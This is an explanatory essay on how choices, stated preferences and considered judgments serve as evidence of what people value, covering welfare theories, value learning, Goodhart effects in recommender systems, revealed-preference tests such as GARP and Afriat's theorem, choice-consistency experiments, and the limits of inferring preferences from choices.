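# Choices, stated preferences and considered judgments as evidence of what people value

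## What counts as evidence of what someone values

No one can directly observe what another person values. Economists, psychologists, pollsters and the engineers who build AI systems infer it from records of what the person buys or clicks on, how she answers a question, how she feels during an activity, how she rates her life, and what she concludes after thinking a matter over. In ordinary cases these records agree. Someone who likes coffee orders it, praises it, enjoys drinking it and has no regrets an hour later. But the records often disagree over food, savings and screen time, which is a problem because a system built on one kind of record will pursue whatever that record happens to measure.

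### Preference, utility, welfare and value learning

A preference is a person's ranking of options from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference is comparative and belongs to somebody. "I would rather have tea than coffee" therefore expresses a preference, but "I like tea" does not, and neither does the impersonal claim that tea is better than coffee. Observers can easily misdescribe the options. A woman who may take either a load of wood or a crate of bricks will rank them differently depending on whether she wants to light a fire or build a shelter, so anyone who sees her take the wood learns as much about her plans as about her taste in materials.

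Economists often write a ranking as a set of numbers, with higher numbers for better options, and call these numbers utility. Where utility is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters. If someone prefers reading to television and television to ironing, the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences as well as 100, 2 and 1, and the gap of 98 in the second set means nothing. Earlier economists had used utility to mean an amount of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure such amounts accurately and that social scientists should settle for the order. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, proposing to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but most economists declined to take this step. But a ranking alone doesn't show how much better one option is than another, or whether one person's gain is larger than someone else's loss.

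Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the words "for that person" with a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for those who receive the money, whether or not it is good for the donor. Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three kinds. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she prefers. According to hedonism, it goes well to the extent that good feelings outweigh bad ones. According to objective list theories, it goes well to the extent that it contains certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that are valuable for more than the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy.

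A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows that the same choices can support different conclusions about whether someone benefits. Suppose a drug is free, always available and creates a strong craving for itself every morning. It gives no pleasure, but going without it causes suffering. The addict would choose the drug as consistently as anyone chooses anything. An observer who simply adds up satisfied desires would have to count the addiction as a benefit, because it meets one more strong desire each day. A hedonist looking at the same behaviour would find no pleasure to count.

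One could treat preferences only as evidence, without choosing among the theories. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, since people care about things other than themselves and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Preferences might still be a fallible guide to welfare, as appetite is to nutrition. That seems the more defensible position, but it requires an account of when preferences are a reliable guide.

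Value learning means trying to infer from human data the goals that an AI system should pursue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a numerical reward, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program receives examples of behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour optimal. This method assumes that people act, more or less, to get what they most prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find a similar assumption in recommender systems and in the training of AI models on human feedback. Under this assumption, engineers can use behaviour as a proxy for preferences, and preferences as a proxy for values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the second substitution, arguing that people construct their preferences from deeper reasons and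 values.

### An invented viewer, and three things to estimate about her

Suppose a woman watches short videos for 90 minutes an evening. When someone asks how long she wants to watch, she says 30 minutes, and she rates the last half hour 3 out of 10. She would pay 5 dollars a month for a limit on her viewing. After seeing a log of her usage, she settles on 45 minutes.

Suppose first that an analyst wants to predict what she will choose tomorrow evening. The best single prediction is 90. A forecast based on her stated wish would be off by an hour, so an engineer planning server capacity would be right to ignore her wish.

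The 90 minutes are much weaker evidence of what is good for her. If welfare consists in good feelings, the score of 3 is direct evidence, although it covers only the last half hour and not the first hour. If welfare consists in a list of goods, it matters whether the videos take time from sleep or friends or from staring at the wall, and none of her figures show which.

Then there is what she endorses, the arrangement of her evenings that she would stand by. The figure of 45 is probably the closest to this, since she reached it knowing the facts of her own behaviour. It still need not be what is best for her, because people also endorse things at their own expense, for the sake of their children or a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences concludes that no single notion of preference seems able to be tightly linked to both choice and welfare, since concern for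 other people, justice and tradition shapes what people choose, while a person's welfare is supposed to be about her own life.

The economics paper *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) draws a related distinction between "revealed preferences", the tastes that would explain someone's observed actions, and "normative preferences", the person's actual interests. It lists five conditions under which the two are more likely to differ: the choice is passive, the decision is complex, the person has little experience of the options, third parties are marketing to her, or the benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Pension saving meets several of these. Many more new staff end up in a plan when their employer enrols them unless they object than when it waits for them to sign up. An analyst who knows the default can forecast enrolment well and have very little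 idea which outcome serves the workers better. The viewer's case is mixed. Her choice is partly passive if the next video starts by itself, and the tiredness comes the next morning, but she has had hundreds of evenings to learn what the videos are like.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things a designer might try to align an AI system with: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, and values in the moral sense. Gabriel finds that each can differ from the next. Behaviour can reveal preferences that harm the person who has them. Informed preferences can't be observed directly, because the analyst has to apply a corrective filter. And something may be in a person's interest without her being entitled to it, as with a profitable theft. More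 broadly, Gabriel argues that people can be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe, so no amount of data about either settles what a system ought to aim at. The data can still be useful, but someone has to choose the target before asking how well the data serve it.

### Six sources

Each kind of evidence records something fairly plain. The step from there to a value takes an assumption, and the assumptions differ.

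| Source | What it records directly | What one must assume to get from it to a value |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | The option a person took and, at best, the ones she passed over | She noticed and understood the alternatives and took the one she ranks highest |
| Answers | Her reply to a particular question | She understood the question, knows her own mind and replied sincerely |
| Considered judgments | Her conclusion after getting information and time | The information was fair, and more of it would not change her mind again |
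| Momentary feelings | Her report of how she feels at that moment | She uses the scale consistently, and the feeling is part of what matters |
| Life ratings | Her score for her life as a whole | She weighs her whole life, by a steady standard, and not just today's mood |
| Attempts to bind oneself | A restriction that she sets or pays for | Her view when she sets the limit deserves more weight than her view when she wants to break it |

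The viewer's 90 minutes are a choice, her 30 an answer, and her 45 a considered judgment. Her 3 out of 10 is a momentary feeling if she gave it while watching, or a memory of one if she gave it the next day. The 5 dollars fall between two rows, since she says she would pay to bind herself but has not yet paid. She has not rated her life, and one such rating would in any case be weak evidence about a single habit.

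Some of the rows are less settled than the table suggests. Economists can test whether a set of choices fits any stable ranking, and sometimes it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret people's answers, either as more behaviour, on a par with a purchase, or as reports from someone with privileged access to her own mind. On the behavioural reading, the viewer's 30 and 90 are two things she did in different circumstances, and there is nothing to explain beyond the circumstances. On the introspective reading, she knows something that is missing from the viewing log. The meaning of life ratings is also open to question. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, contains an argument that equating welfare with life satisfaction is really a desire theory, one concerned with desires about one's life as a whole. If so,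 life ratings are closer to preferences than to the feelings they appear to measure.

The six sources are also in different units, such as minutes, a score out of 10 and a monthly price, so they have no meaningful average. Any rule for weighing them depends on a judgment about which matters most.

### Predicting with a measure and optimising it

An imperfect measure can be good enough for prediction and still do damage as a goal. Suppose a platform scores 1,000 videos by how much a viewer will value them, and the scores are right for 999 and far too high for one. These are excellent predictions overall, but a program that always plays the highest-scoring video may play her the one mistake every evening. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) contains a theorem to this effect. When someone chooses by a stand-in for the true objective, the possible loss depends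 on how fairly the stand-in scores at least one near-best option and on its largest overestimate of any option. A single large overestimate can therefore be enough to cause a large loss. The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss, so a flawed measure won't necessarily produce the worst case.

According to Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports a more exact version, in which the outcome depends on how common extreme errors in the measure are compared with extreme amounts of real value. If extreme errors are common enough, the top-scoring options owe their scores mostly to error, and selecting harder brings no further benefit. If they are more common still, selecting harder makes the true result worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that some proxies remain good enough when optimised,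 and that the way to find out is to validate them under the selection pressure they will actually face.

In a second mechanism, the optimiser changes what it offers, so the problem does not depend on scoring errors of this kind. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. Their model gives each user two decision-makers. The far-sighted one gets value from each video until she has had enough, and would then rather do something else. The impulsive one moves on to the next video whenever the current one is gripping enough, which happens with some fixed probability. Once the far-sighted self has had enough,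 the user stops watching only when a video fails to grip the impulsive self.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a measure of viewing time. Suppose the user wants 10 videos on average, each worth 2 to her, and the time each video takes would be worth 1 to her if she spent it on something else. Unwanted videos are worth nothing, so each one reduces her net gain by 1. If half of all videos are gripping, she watches on average one more than she wants, for a total of 11 and a net gain of 9. If the platform raises the gripping share to 90 per cent, the average visit grows to 19 videos and her net gain falls to 1. If the platform instead found better material, so that she wanted 18 videos and watched one too many, the average visit would also last 19 videos, but her net gain would be 17. If the gripping share rises to 92 per cent, the expected net gain turns negative and the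 far-sighted self stops visiting altogether, which is how Kleinberg and his co-authors explain heavy users who abruptly quit.

In this model, the platform aims only to make users happy, but it harms them because it treats viewing time as evidence of preference. The model is theoretical, so it does not show how often this happens on real platforms. It also rests on the openly stated assumption that the preferences of a person's far-sighted self are the real ones. Someone could object that a viewer who is tired in the evening is sometimes right about what she needs.

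According to *Behavior Latticing* (2026), recommender systems still optimise for clicks, viewing time and likes by default. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that such signals over-represent quick, reactive behaviour. A program that only forecasts that the viewer will watch for 90 minutes an evening doesn't change how long she watches, but one that maximises her viewing time counts a rise to 100 minutes as an improvement and ignores her rating of 3 out of 10.

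## Testing whether choices fit a stable preference

Testing whether choices fit a stable preference takes more than one choice, because any single choice fits a ranking that puts the chosen option on top. Two choices can contradict each other if prices or budgets changed between them. Samuelson based his 1938 proposal on a rule against such contradictions, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule from pairs of choices to longer chains. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite shopping record free of contradictions fits some well-behaved preference. Hal Varian restated Afriat's condition in 1982 in the form that economists now use. An analyst can use these results to refute the claim that someone's purchases follow one stable preference, without first guessing what that preference is.

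### How purchases contradict each other

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the basket she bought is *directly revealed preferred* to the other. The preference is strict if the other basket was cheaper, since she could have bought it and had money left over. A basket is *indirectly revealed preferred* to another when a chain of direct comparisons connects them. For example, a shopper who buys A when she could afford B, and at other prices buys B when she could afford C, indirectly reveals a preference for A over C, even if she never faced a choice between those two.

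Samuelson's weak axiom requires that if one basket is directly revealed preferred to a different one, the reverse never holds. A hypothetical shopper buys only bread and cheese. One week bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. The next week bread costs 2 and cheese costs 1, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses.

| | Cost of 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | Cost of 4 loaves, 2 cheeses |
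|---|---|---|
| Week 1, prices (1, 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Week 2, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

Each week she spent 10 when the basket she turned down would have cost 8. Each basket is therefore revealed preferred to the other, which violates the weak axiom. Her choices look odd even without the arithmetic, because she always bought more of whichever food was more expensive.

Some contradictions only appear across three or more purchases. Suppose someone buys a kilo of fruit each week, always for 2. She buys apples when pears cost 1 and plums 3, pears when plums cost 1 and apples 3, and plums when apples cost 1 and pears 3. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they imply that she prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles of any length. It requires that if basket A is revealed preferred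 to basket B, directly or through a chain, then A must have cost at least as much as B when she bought B. GARP allows ties, so a shopper who is indifferent between two baskets of equal cost may buy one today and the other tomorrow.

### Afriat's theorem

Afriat's theorem states that a finite record of prices and a person's purchases satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains it. A function explains the record if it scores each basket the person bought at least as high as any other basket they could have afforded at the time. "Increasing" means that more of everything is better. Without some such requirement, indifference among all baskets would explain any record.

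A shopper with such a utility function never violates GARP, because utility can only stay level or fall along a chain of revealed preferences. If a chain with a strict step returned to its starting point, the first basket would have to be better than itself, which is impossible.

The converse is more surprising, since it means building a utility function from purchase records alone. A proof in the survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, assigns each purchase a utility level and a positive weight, which can be read as the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion. The proof then compares any new basket with each past purchase. It takes how much more or less the new basket would have cost at that day's prices, multiplies the difference by the purchase's weight, and adds the purchase's utility level. The lowest result is the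 new basket's utility. A basket the buyer could have afforded on a given day can't have higher utility than the one she bought, because that day's calculation adds zero or a negative amount to the utility level of her purchase.

The construction works only if each basket she bought gets its own assigned level, so no other day's calculation may give it less. Leaving ties aside, one can list the baskets so that each stands above all those it is revealed preferred to, but only because the record contains no cycles. Working down the list, one gives each basket a level low enough to satisfy the calculations from the baskets above it. When she bought that basket, she could not have afforded any of those above it, so a large enough weight on their extra cost stops that day's calculation from giving them less than their assigned levels.

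The theorem makes the test very general, because the analyst doesn't have to pick a formula for utility. But many different utility functions will usually fit the same record of choices, so passing the test leaves much of the preference unknown.

### How large is the contradiction?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase in a hundred is enough to fail it. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index in 1972, also known as the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we multiply what the shopper spent on each occasion by a number *e* between 0 and 1, and treat her basket as revealed preferred only to baskets that cost no more than this reduced amount. The index is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. A score of 1 means there were none.

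In the bread and cheese example, an *e* of 0.9 reduces each week's spending from 10 to 9. The other basket, at 8, is still cheaper, so the contradiction remains. An *e* of 0.8 reduces the spending to 8, so the other basket is no longer strictly cheaper, GARP holds, and the index is 0.8. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian (1990) interprets the index's shortfall from 1 as the share of income that the consumer may be wasting. If the week 1 basket is at least as good as the week 2 basket, she wasted 2 of her 10 in week 2, because she could have bought the week 1 basket for 8.

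Breaking one link breaks a cycle, so the index can be high even when the rejected basket in another link was much cheaper than the chosen one. If week 2 prices had been 1.75 and 1.50, the rejected basket would have cost 9.50 that week and the index would be 0.95, although the week 1 comparison would be unchanged. The index also doesn't distinguish one bad purchase among many good ones from widespread inconsistency.

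The index has no natural threshold for passing. Varian suggested 0.95, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", apparently referring to the conventions of statistics. He applied the index to purchases by 38 long-term patients at a New York hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on cigarettes, sweets, clothes and other items. The experimenters halved and doubled prices over seven weeks. Nine patients violated GARP at least once, and the lowest index was 0.81.

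### Running the test

1. Record the prices and quantities for every purchase, and with them the budget.
2. Calculate what each basket would have cost at each set of prices, as in the table above. Wherever another basket would have cost no more than the one she bought, mark a direct revealed preference, and mark it as strict if the other basket was cheaper.
3. Follow the marks from basket to basket, looking for a chain that returns to its start and includes a strict step.
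4. If there is one, lower *e* until no such chain remains. The value reached is the index.
5. Simulate shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets, and compare their results with hers.

Stephen Bronars introduced the last step in 1987 to measure a test's power, meaning its ability to catch behaviour that follows no preference. Suppose a shopper with 10 to spend picks a random point on each of the two budgets in the bread and cheese example. Her choices contradict each other only if she could have afforded her week 1 basket in week 2 and her week 2 basket in week 1. Each has a probability of one third, so the chance of both is one ninth. Someone choosing at random would therefore pass eight times out of nine, so a pass is weak evidence of a stable preference.

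Some records of choices can't fail the test. If prices stay the same while a shopper's income rises, she could never have afforded her later baskets earlier, so her choices can't form a cycle. If neither prices nor spending change, all her baskets cost the same and every comparison is a tie. A log of the evenings someone spends on a free video service has much the same defect, because the terms on which she chooses hardly vary.

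### A Dutch panel

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a more demanding test with 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account along a line on the screen. On one line, they could take 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red, so each blue point given up added about two thirds of a red point. The computer picked one of the two accounts with equal odds, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it paid out one randomly chosen round at four points to the euro. The lines varied in slope and position, so they often crossed.

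The average index was 0.881. About 23 per cent of participants had no violations, and 45 per cent scored above 0.95. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random. All of them violated GARP, and their average index was 0.659, so chance alone does not explain the real participants' consistency. Average scores were lower among older participants and among those with less education or income.

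Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with wealth, using the score of the household member most involved in the household's finances. Their main analysis covered 517 households. A score one standard deviation higher, about 0.14 on the index, was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. The estimate changed little when they added past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. They conclude that the index captures a general ability to make decisions.

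The data don't fully support that conclusion. The correlation comes from a fairly small sample in which people reported their own wealth, and something the panel did not measure could raise both wealth and consistency. With a stricter index that Varian devised, the correlation was significant only at the 10 per cent level. But if consistency in an experiment does reflect a general ability, the same people should also be consistent when they shop.

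### Supermarket purchases

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, checked this using two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They also gave these customers a version of the two-account task. The average index was almost identical, 0.946 for the shopping and 0.941 for the task, but a person's score in one was essentially unrelated to their score in the other. Even for shopping alone, a person's scores from different years were only weakly correlated. This is strong evidence against treating one score as a measure of how well someone decides in general.

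The supermarket average is also less impressive than it looks. It was well above the average for shoppers simulated by Bronars's method, but those shoppers might spend everything on meat one month and everything on vegetables the next. Chen and colleagues therefore used a stricter comparison. They kept each customer's monthly prices and budgets but shuffled her spending shares among the months. Only 23 per cent of customers were significantly more consistent than their shuffled data at the 5 per cent level, against 77 per cent in the experimental task. The other customers may still have had stable preferences. A shopper who spends roughly the same share on meat every month will score well in any order, so shuffling is a poor test of whether her preferences are stable.

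Flaws in the records can make consistent choices look contradictory. The researchers used shelf prices to compute each customer's meat price, dividing her spending by the kilos she bought. If she moved from cheap cuts to expensive ones, the price of meat appeared to rise even if no shelf price had changed. Membership card records also miss what her household bought elsewhere. Small errors can matter even in a tightly controlled setting. Varian cites the original hospital experimenters, who thought a one-token mistake could explain the violations of at least five patients.

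A shopper may also fail the test without having made a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that customers' preferences in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, with a shift from meat towards vegetables. Someone with a steady preference for fresh greens can therefore fail a test that pools the seasons. In the experimental task, choices were more consistent in the second half than in the first, which suggests that some early violations occurred because people were still learning the task. An analyst who finds a cycle should therefore check for errors in the prices and changes in circumstances before concluding that the shopper has no stable preference. Asking the shopper may also help, since people sometimes revise their choices when someone points out a conflict.

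### Consistent choices can still be bad ones

GARP places no restriction on what a person pursues. Someone who wrongly believes that a supplement prevents colds can buy it with perfect consistency at every price. Someone who follows a crude rule of thumb can also make consistent choices, and the utility function that fits her purchases may then have little to do with what she wants.

In the Dutch experiment, a participant who put all her points into the blue account in every round would score a perfect 1, because her choices would fit a preference for blue points alone. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue points were more expensive, she could have won more money by choosing red. About 2.5 per cent of participants put all or almost all their points into the same account nearly every time.

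To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's record, with the colours and their prices swapped. The swap should make no difference to someone who cares only about money. If the loaves and cheeses in the earlier example were blue and red points, the week 2 purchase would mirror the week 1 purchase, so the index of a participant who made only the week 1 purchase would fall from 1 to 0.8. Across the panel, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The correction assumes that more money at the same odds is better, a standard that comes from outside the choices. For most purchases, including bread and cheese, an analyst has no such standard.

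## Working out what choice data can identify

If a shopper's purchases pass the consistency test, they fit at least one stable preference, and usually many. Economists ask whether any amount of data could single out one of these candidates, a question they call identification. More purchases rule out some candidates, but ruling out others requires information about what the shopper believed, what she noticed and what would have happened if she had done nothing.

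### How far a few purchases narrow the range

In 1982 Varian showed, along with his version of Afriat's test, how to put bounds on what a shopper prefers and on what she would buy at prices she hasn't faced. Suppose a loaf of bread and a cheese each cost 1, and a shopper with 12 to spend buys 6 of each. The next week bread still costs 1 but cheese costs 3, and with 22 to spend she buys 10 loaves and 4 cheeses. Her choices are consistent, but they don't show which basket she prefers, because each week she couldn't afford the other one. The second basket would have cost 14 in week 1, and the first would have cost 24 in week 2.

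The two purchases restrict what she can consistently buy in a third week, when bread costs 1, cheese costs 2 and she has 18 to spend. Both old baskets would now cost exactly 18. If she spent everything and bought more than 6 cheeses, her new basket would have cost less than 12 in week 1, when she chose 6 of each instead. She would be turning down a basket she had already revealed to be better. The week 2 purchase rules out fewer than 4 cheeses in the same way. With no data, the analyst could say only that she would buy between 0 and 9 cheeses. The week 1 purchase narrows the range to between 0 and 6, and the week 2 purchase narrows it to between 4 and 6.

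The range narrows because the budgets cross, so each week the shopper can afford some baskets that she can't afford in another. If she instead had 24 to spend at week 1 prices, she could buy any basket costing 24 without contradicting her earlier purchases. Her third purchase may also help to rank the two earlier baskets. If she buys 6 of each again, she reveals that she likes this basket at least as much as the 10 loaves and 4 cheeses. If she buys 8 loaves and 5 cheeses, she reveals that she likes them at least as much as either earlier basket, but not which of those two she prefers.

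Even a complete ranking would show only the order in which someone prefers her options. To estimate how much more she wants one option than another, analysts often look at how consistently she picks it over the other.

### Strength of preference and noise

People don't always choose the same thing from the same menu. In a random utility model, a person has a usual utility for each option, adds a random error to it on each occasion, and takes the option with the highest total. The error may stand for a passing mood, a slip, or something that the analyst failed to record. In the logit version of the model, the probability that she chooses A over B is

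P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/s))

where u_A and u_B are the usual utilities, e is about 2.718, and s is the size of the noise. If the utilities are equal, she picks A half the time. As the gap between them grows relative to the noise, the probability approaches 100 per cent.

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee on 73 per cent of mornings. A utility gap of 1 with noise of 1 and a gap of 2 with noise of 2 both fit this, because only the ratio enters the formula. Observing a thousand more mornings would give a more precise estimate of the percentage but still not separate the two explanations. Analysts usually set the noise, s, to 1 by convention.

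The convention causes trouble when an analyst compares people. If a second person picks tea on 88 per cent of mornings, her ratio is 2. She may care twice as much about tea as the first person does, or care equally and choose with half the noise. The same problem arises when comparing survey answers with purchases, so anyone who pools them must first rescale them to a common noise level. But an analyst can still compare how much one person values different things, because the noise cancels. If a dollar off the price of tea raises her ratio by 0.5, and a queue ten minutes shorter raises it by 1, then the ten minutes are worth 2 dollars to her at any noise level.

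Building on a 1960 observation by Block and Marschak, Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data do not separate utility from perception. The tea drinker may like tea only slightly, or she may like it a great deal but often misread the menu. The logit formula assumes that errors favour neither option, so the one she picks more often is the one she prefers. But false beliefs, overlooked options and defaults can push most of her choices in the same direction, and then collecting more choices does not help.

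### What the chooser believed

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. Suppose a man rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 1. He will carry it if his estimate of the chance of rain, multiplied by how much he minds getting wet, exceeds 1. He may think the chance is 20 per cent and rate getting wet at 10, or think it is 80 per cent and rate getting wet at 2.5. The product is 2 in both cases, so he carries the umbrella. An observer who knows which forecast he read can begin to tell these cases apart.

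False beliefs can lead people to choose the opposite of what they prefer. A woman with a nut allergy who takes a slice of almond cake, thinking it is plain, has not shown that she prefers almond cake to no cake.

### What she noticed

Shoppers also overlook things. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, give the example of someone who reads only the first page of search results and takes the best item there. Her favourite may be on the second page, so her choice does not show that she prefers the chosen item to those on later pages. If an analyst puts no limits on what she could have overlooked, her choices fit every possible preference, because she might have noticed only the item she chose.

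Masatlioglu and colleagues make progress by assuming that when an option the chooser hasn't noticed disappears, she still notices the same options as before. This holds for someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers or the most advertised brands. It can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing one ignored product makes another stand out.

Suppose a shopper picks phone A when the shop sells A, B and C. The shop then drops B, and she switches to C. If she had overlooked B, she would have noticed the same phones after its removal and picked A again. She must therefore have noticed B, and since she took A, she prefers A to B. We still can't tell whether she prefers A or C. She may prefer C but have missed it at first, or prefer A but have missed it later.

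The usual consistency test would count her switch as a contradiction, but this method uses it as evidence of her preferences. If removing unchosen options never changes what she picks, the method yields no ranking, because a shopper who notices only what she takes could have made the same choices. Finding out what she noticed then requires another source, such as eye tracking or a log of what appeared on her screen.

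### What would have happened if she had done nothing

In April 1998 a large American company began to enrol new employees in its 401(k) pension plan unless they opted out. Earlier recruits had to sign up. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) found that 86 per cent of employees hired under automatic enrolment took part, against 49 per cent of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had more time to join. The default was to put 3 per cent of pay into a money market fund, which holds low-risk, short-term debt. A substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled employees kept both the rate and the fund, although few earlier recruits had chosen that combination.

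If the two groups were otherwise alike, and nobody acted just to defy the default, these figures imply that roughly 49 per cent of employees would join on their own, 14 per cent would opt out if enrolled, and 37 per cent would stay with whichever default they were given. Joining or opting out gives some evidence of what those employees want. For the other 37 per cent, the enrolment record mainly shows which default the company used.

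Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees who took the default as investment advice. An employee who never got round to filling in the form has revealed very little about what she values. One who took the 3 per cent as a recommendation did make a choice, but she based it on what she thought her employer advised, and the employer may not have meant to give advice.

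### Ranking options when choices conflict

When a person's choices conflict, *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008, final version 2009) proposes counting one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. This rule is more cautious than declaring one of the conflicting choices to be the true one. Bernheim and Rangel think choices can guide decisions about a person's welfare simply because they are her choices, and they don't claim that the rule uncovers a hidden preference.

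To apply the rule, the analyst must separate the options from the conditions under which a person chooses. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses for her. A red car is still red when someone else picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The time at which she chooses has no meaning once the planner is choosing, so it belongs to the conditions. Bernheim and Rangel also count defaults and the order of a list as conditions. Analysts may draw this line in different places, and their rankings will then differ.

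If an employee would stay in the pension plan when the company enrolled her by default, but stay out when it did not, neither outcome counts as better for her. If she would join under either default, joining counts as better. In practice, the analyst sees each employee start the job under only one default, and so needs a model of what she would have done under the other.

The resulting rankings can have gaps, but they cannot be circular. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would lose to another option. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that she always chooses something. As an example of a gap, suppose she takes A from A and B, B from B and C, C from A and C, and A from all three. The rule ranks A above B and B above C, but it does not rank A against C, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

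Each new conflict between choices can remove a ranking, and no later choice can restore it. If someone picks tea on 999 mornings and coffee on the thousandth, the rule ranks neither above the other. It is therefore a poor match for random utility models. In the logit formula, every option has some chance of being chosen, so with enough observations the rule would rank nothing.

When choices conflict only slightly, the rule preserves much of the ranking. Suppose a buyer will pay somewhere between 10 and 20 dollars for a bottle of wine, depending on an irrelevant number she has just seen. The rule ranks buying above not buying at 8 dollars and below it at 25 dollars, but between 10 and 20 dollars it doesn't rank either option above the other. If the number moved her limit only between 14 and 15 dollars, the rule would leave just that one-dollar range unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that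 their rule approaches the standard one as the conflicts shrink.

Conflicts over time can limit the rule much more. Suppose a woman values any future payment at 95 per cent of the same sum today, however long the wait. If she makes a single decision today, she will give up 100 dollars in 30 days for anything over 95 dollars now. If she instead decides day by day, on day 29 she would take anything over 95 dollars rather than wait for the 100. On day 28, foreseeing this, she would take anything over about 90 dollars. Working back to today in the same way, she would take anything over about 21 dollars. The rule counts both ways of deciding, so it can't rank the 100 dollars against any immediate sum between about 21 and 95 dollars. If the payment is a year away, the lower figure falls below a millionth of a dollar. Bernheim and Rangel accept that, with time periods as short as a day, their rule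 may be useful for brief procrastination but not for retirement saving.

### Discarding suspect choices

An analyst can recover some rankings by leaving out choices that are poor guides to what a person values. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice mainly when the person misperceived her options, because she overlooked some of them, forgot a relevant fact, misjudged the consequences or was slow to learn from experience. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who are injured or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the street. These crossings don't show that the visitors wanted to be hit, so Bernheim and Rangel would set them aside and rely on occasions when the pedestrian noticed the traffic. They would accept evidence of such mistakes from tests of a person's knowledge, from psychology and from brain scans.

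This procedure assumes that the analyst can identify a failure of information without relying on her own dislike of the result. That is fairly easy with the pedestrian but harder with pensions, since an employee who leaves the form in a drawer may fully understand the plan. The procedure also assumes that enough sound choices remain. For people with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel would substitute the choices of similar people whose decisions are not suspect.

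A person's choices can conflict even when none of them was misinformed. Someone may choose one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Temptation may distort the later choice, but the earlier one may be too abstract because the moment is still far off, and Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices alone can't settle which to follow. They doubt that following the more common choice helps, because there are many ways to count choices and people may decide best under rare conditions.

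If the analyst fails to discard a suspect choice, Bernheim and Rangel's rule can rank options wrongly, not just leave them unranked. If a shopper overlooks X whenever Y is on the shelf, she will never choose X when Y is available, and the rule will rank Y above X even if she would like X better. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a case in which the rule ranks two options one way and their own method infers the opposite preference. Bernheim and Rangel can answer that the analyst should have discarded those choices, but the analyst would have needed evidence about attention to know that.

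### Is a preference more than a pattern of choices?

The need for evidence beyond choices is a problem for anyone who follows Samuelson in defining preferences by choices alone. Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people sometimes act from commitment, as when someone joins a boycott that leaves her worse off. If economists call whatever she does her preference, they can't distinguish what she wants for herself from what she thinks she owes to others. In later work Sen described a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines the last one. Her choices look inconsistent if the options are described only as "an apple" and "nothing". They make sense once an observer also knows her reason for declining, which is that she objects to taking the last apple.

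Hausman argues that preferences can't simply be choices, mainly because the same choice can come from different pairs of preferences and beliefs, as in the umbrella example. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as the weather on their wedding day.

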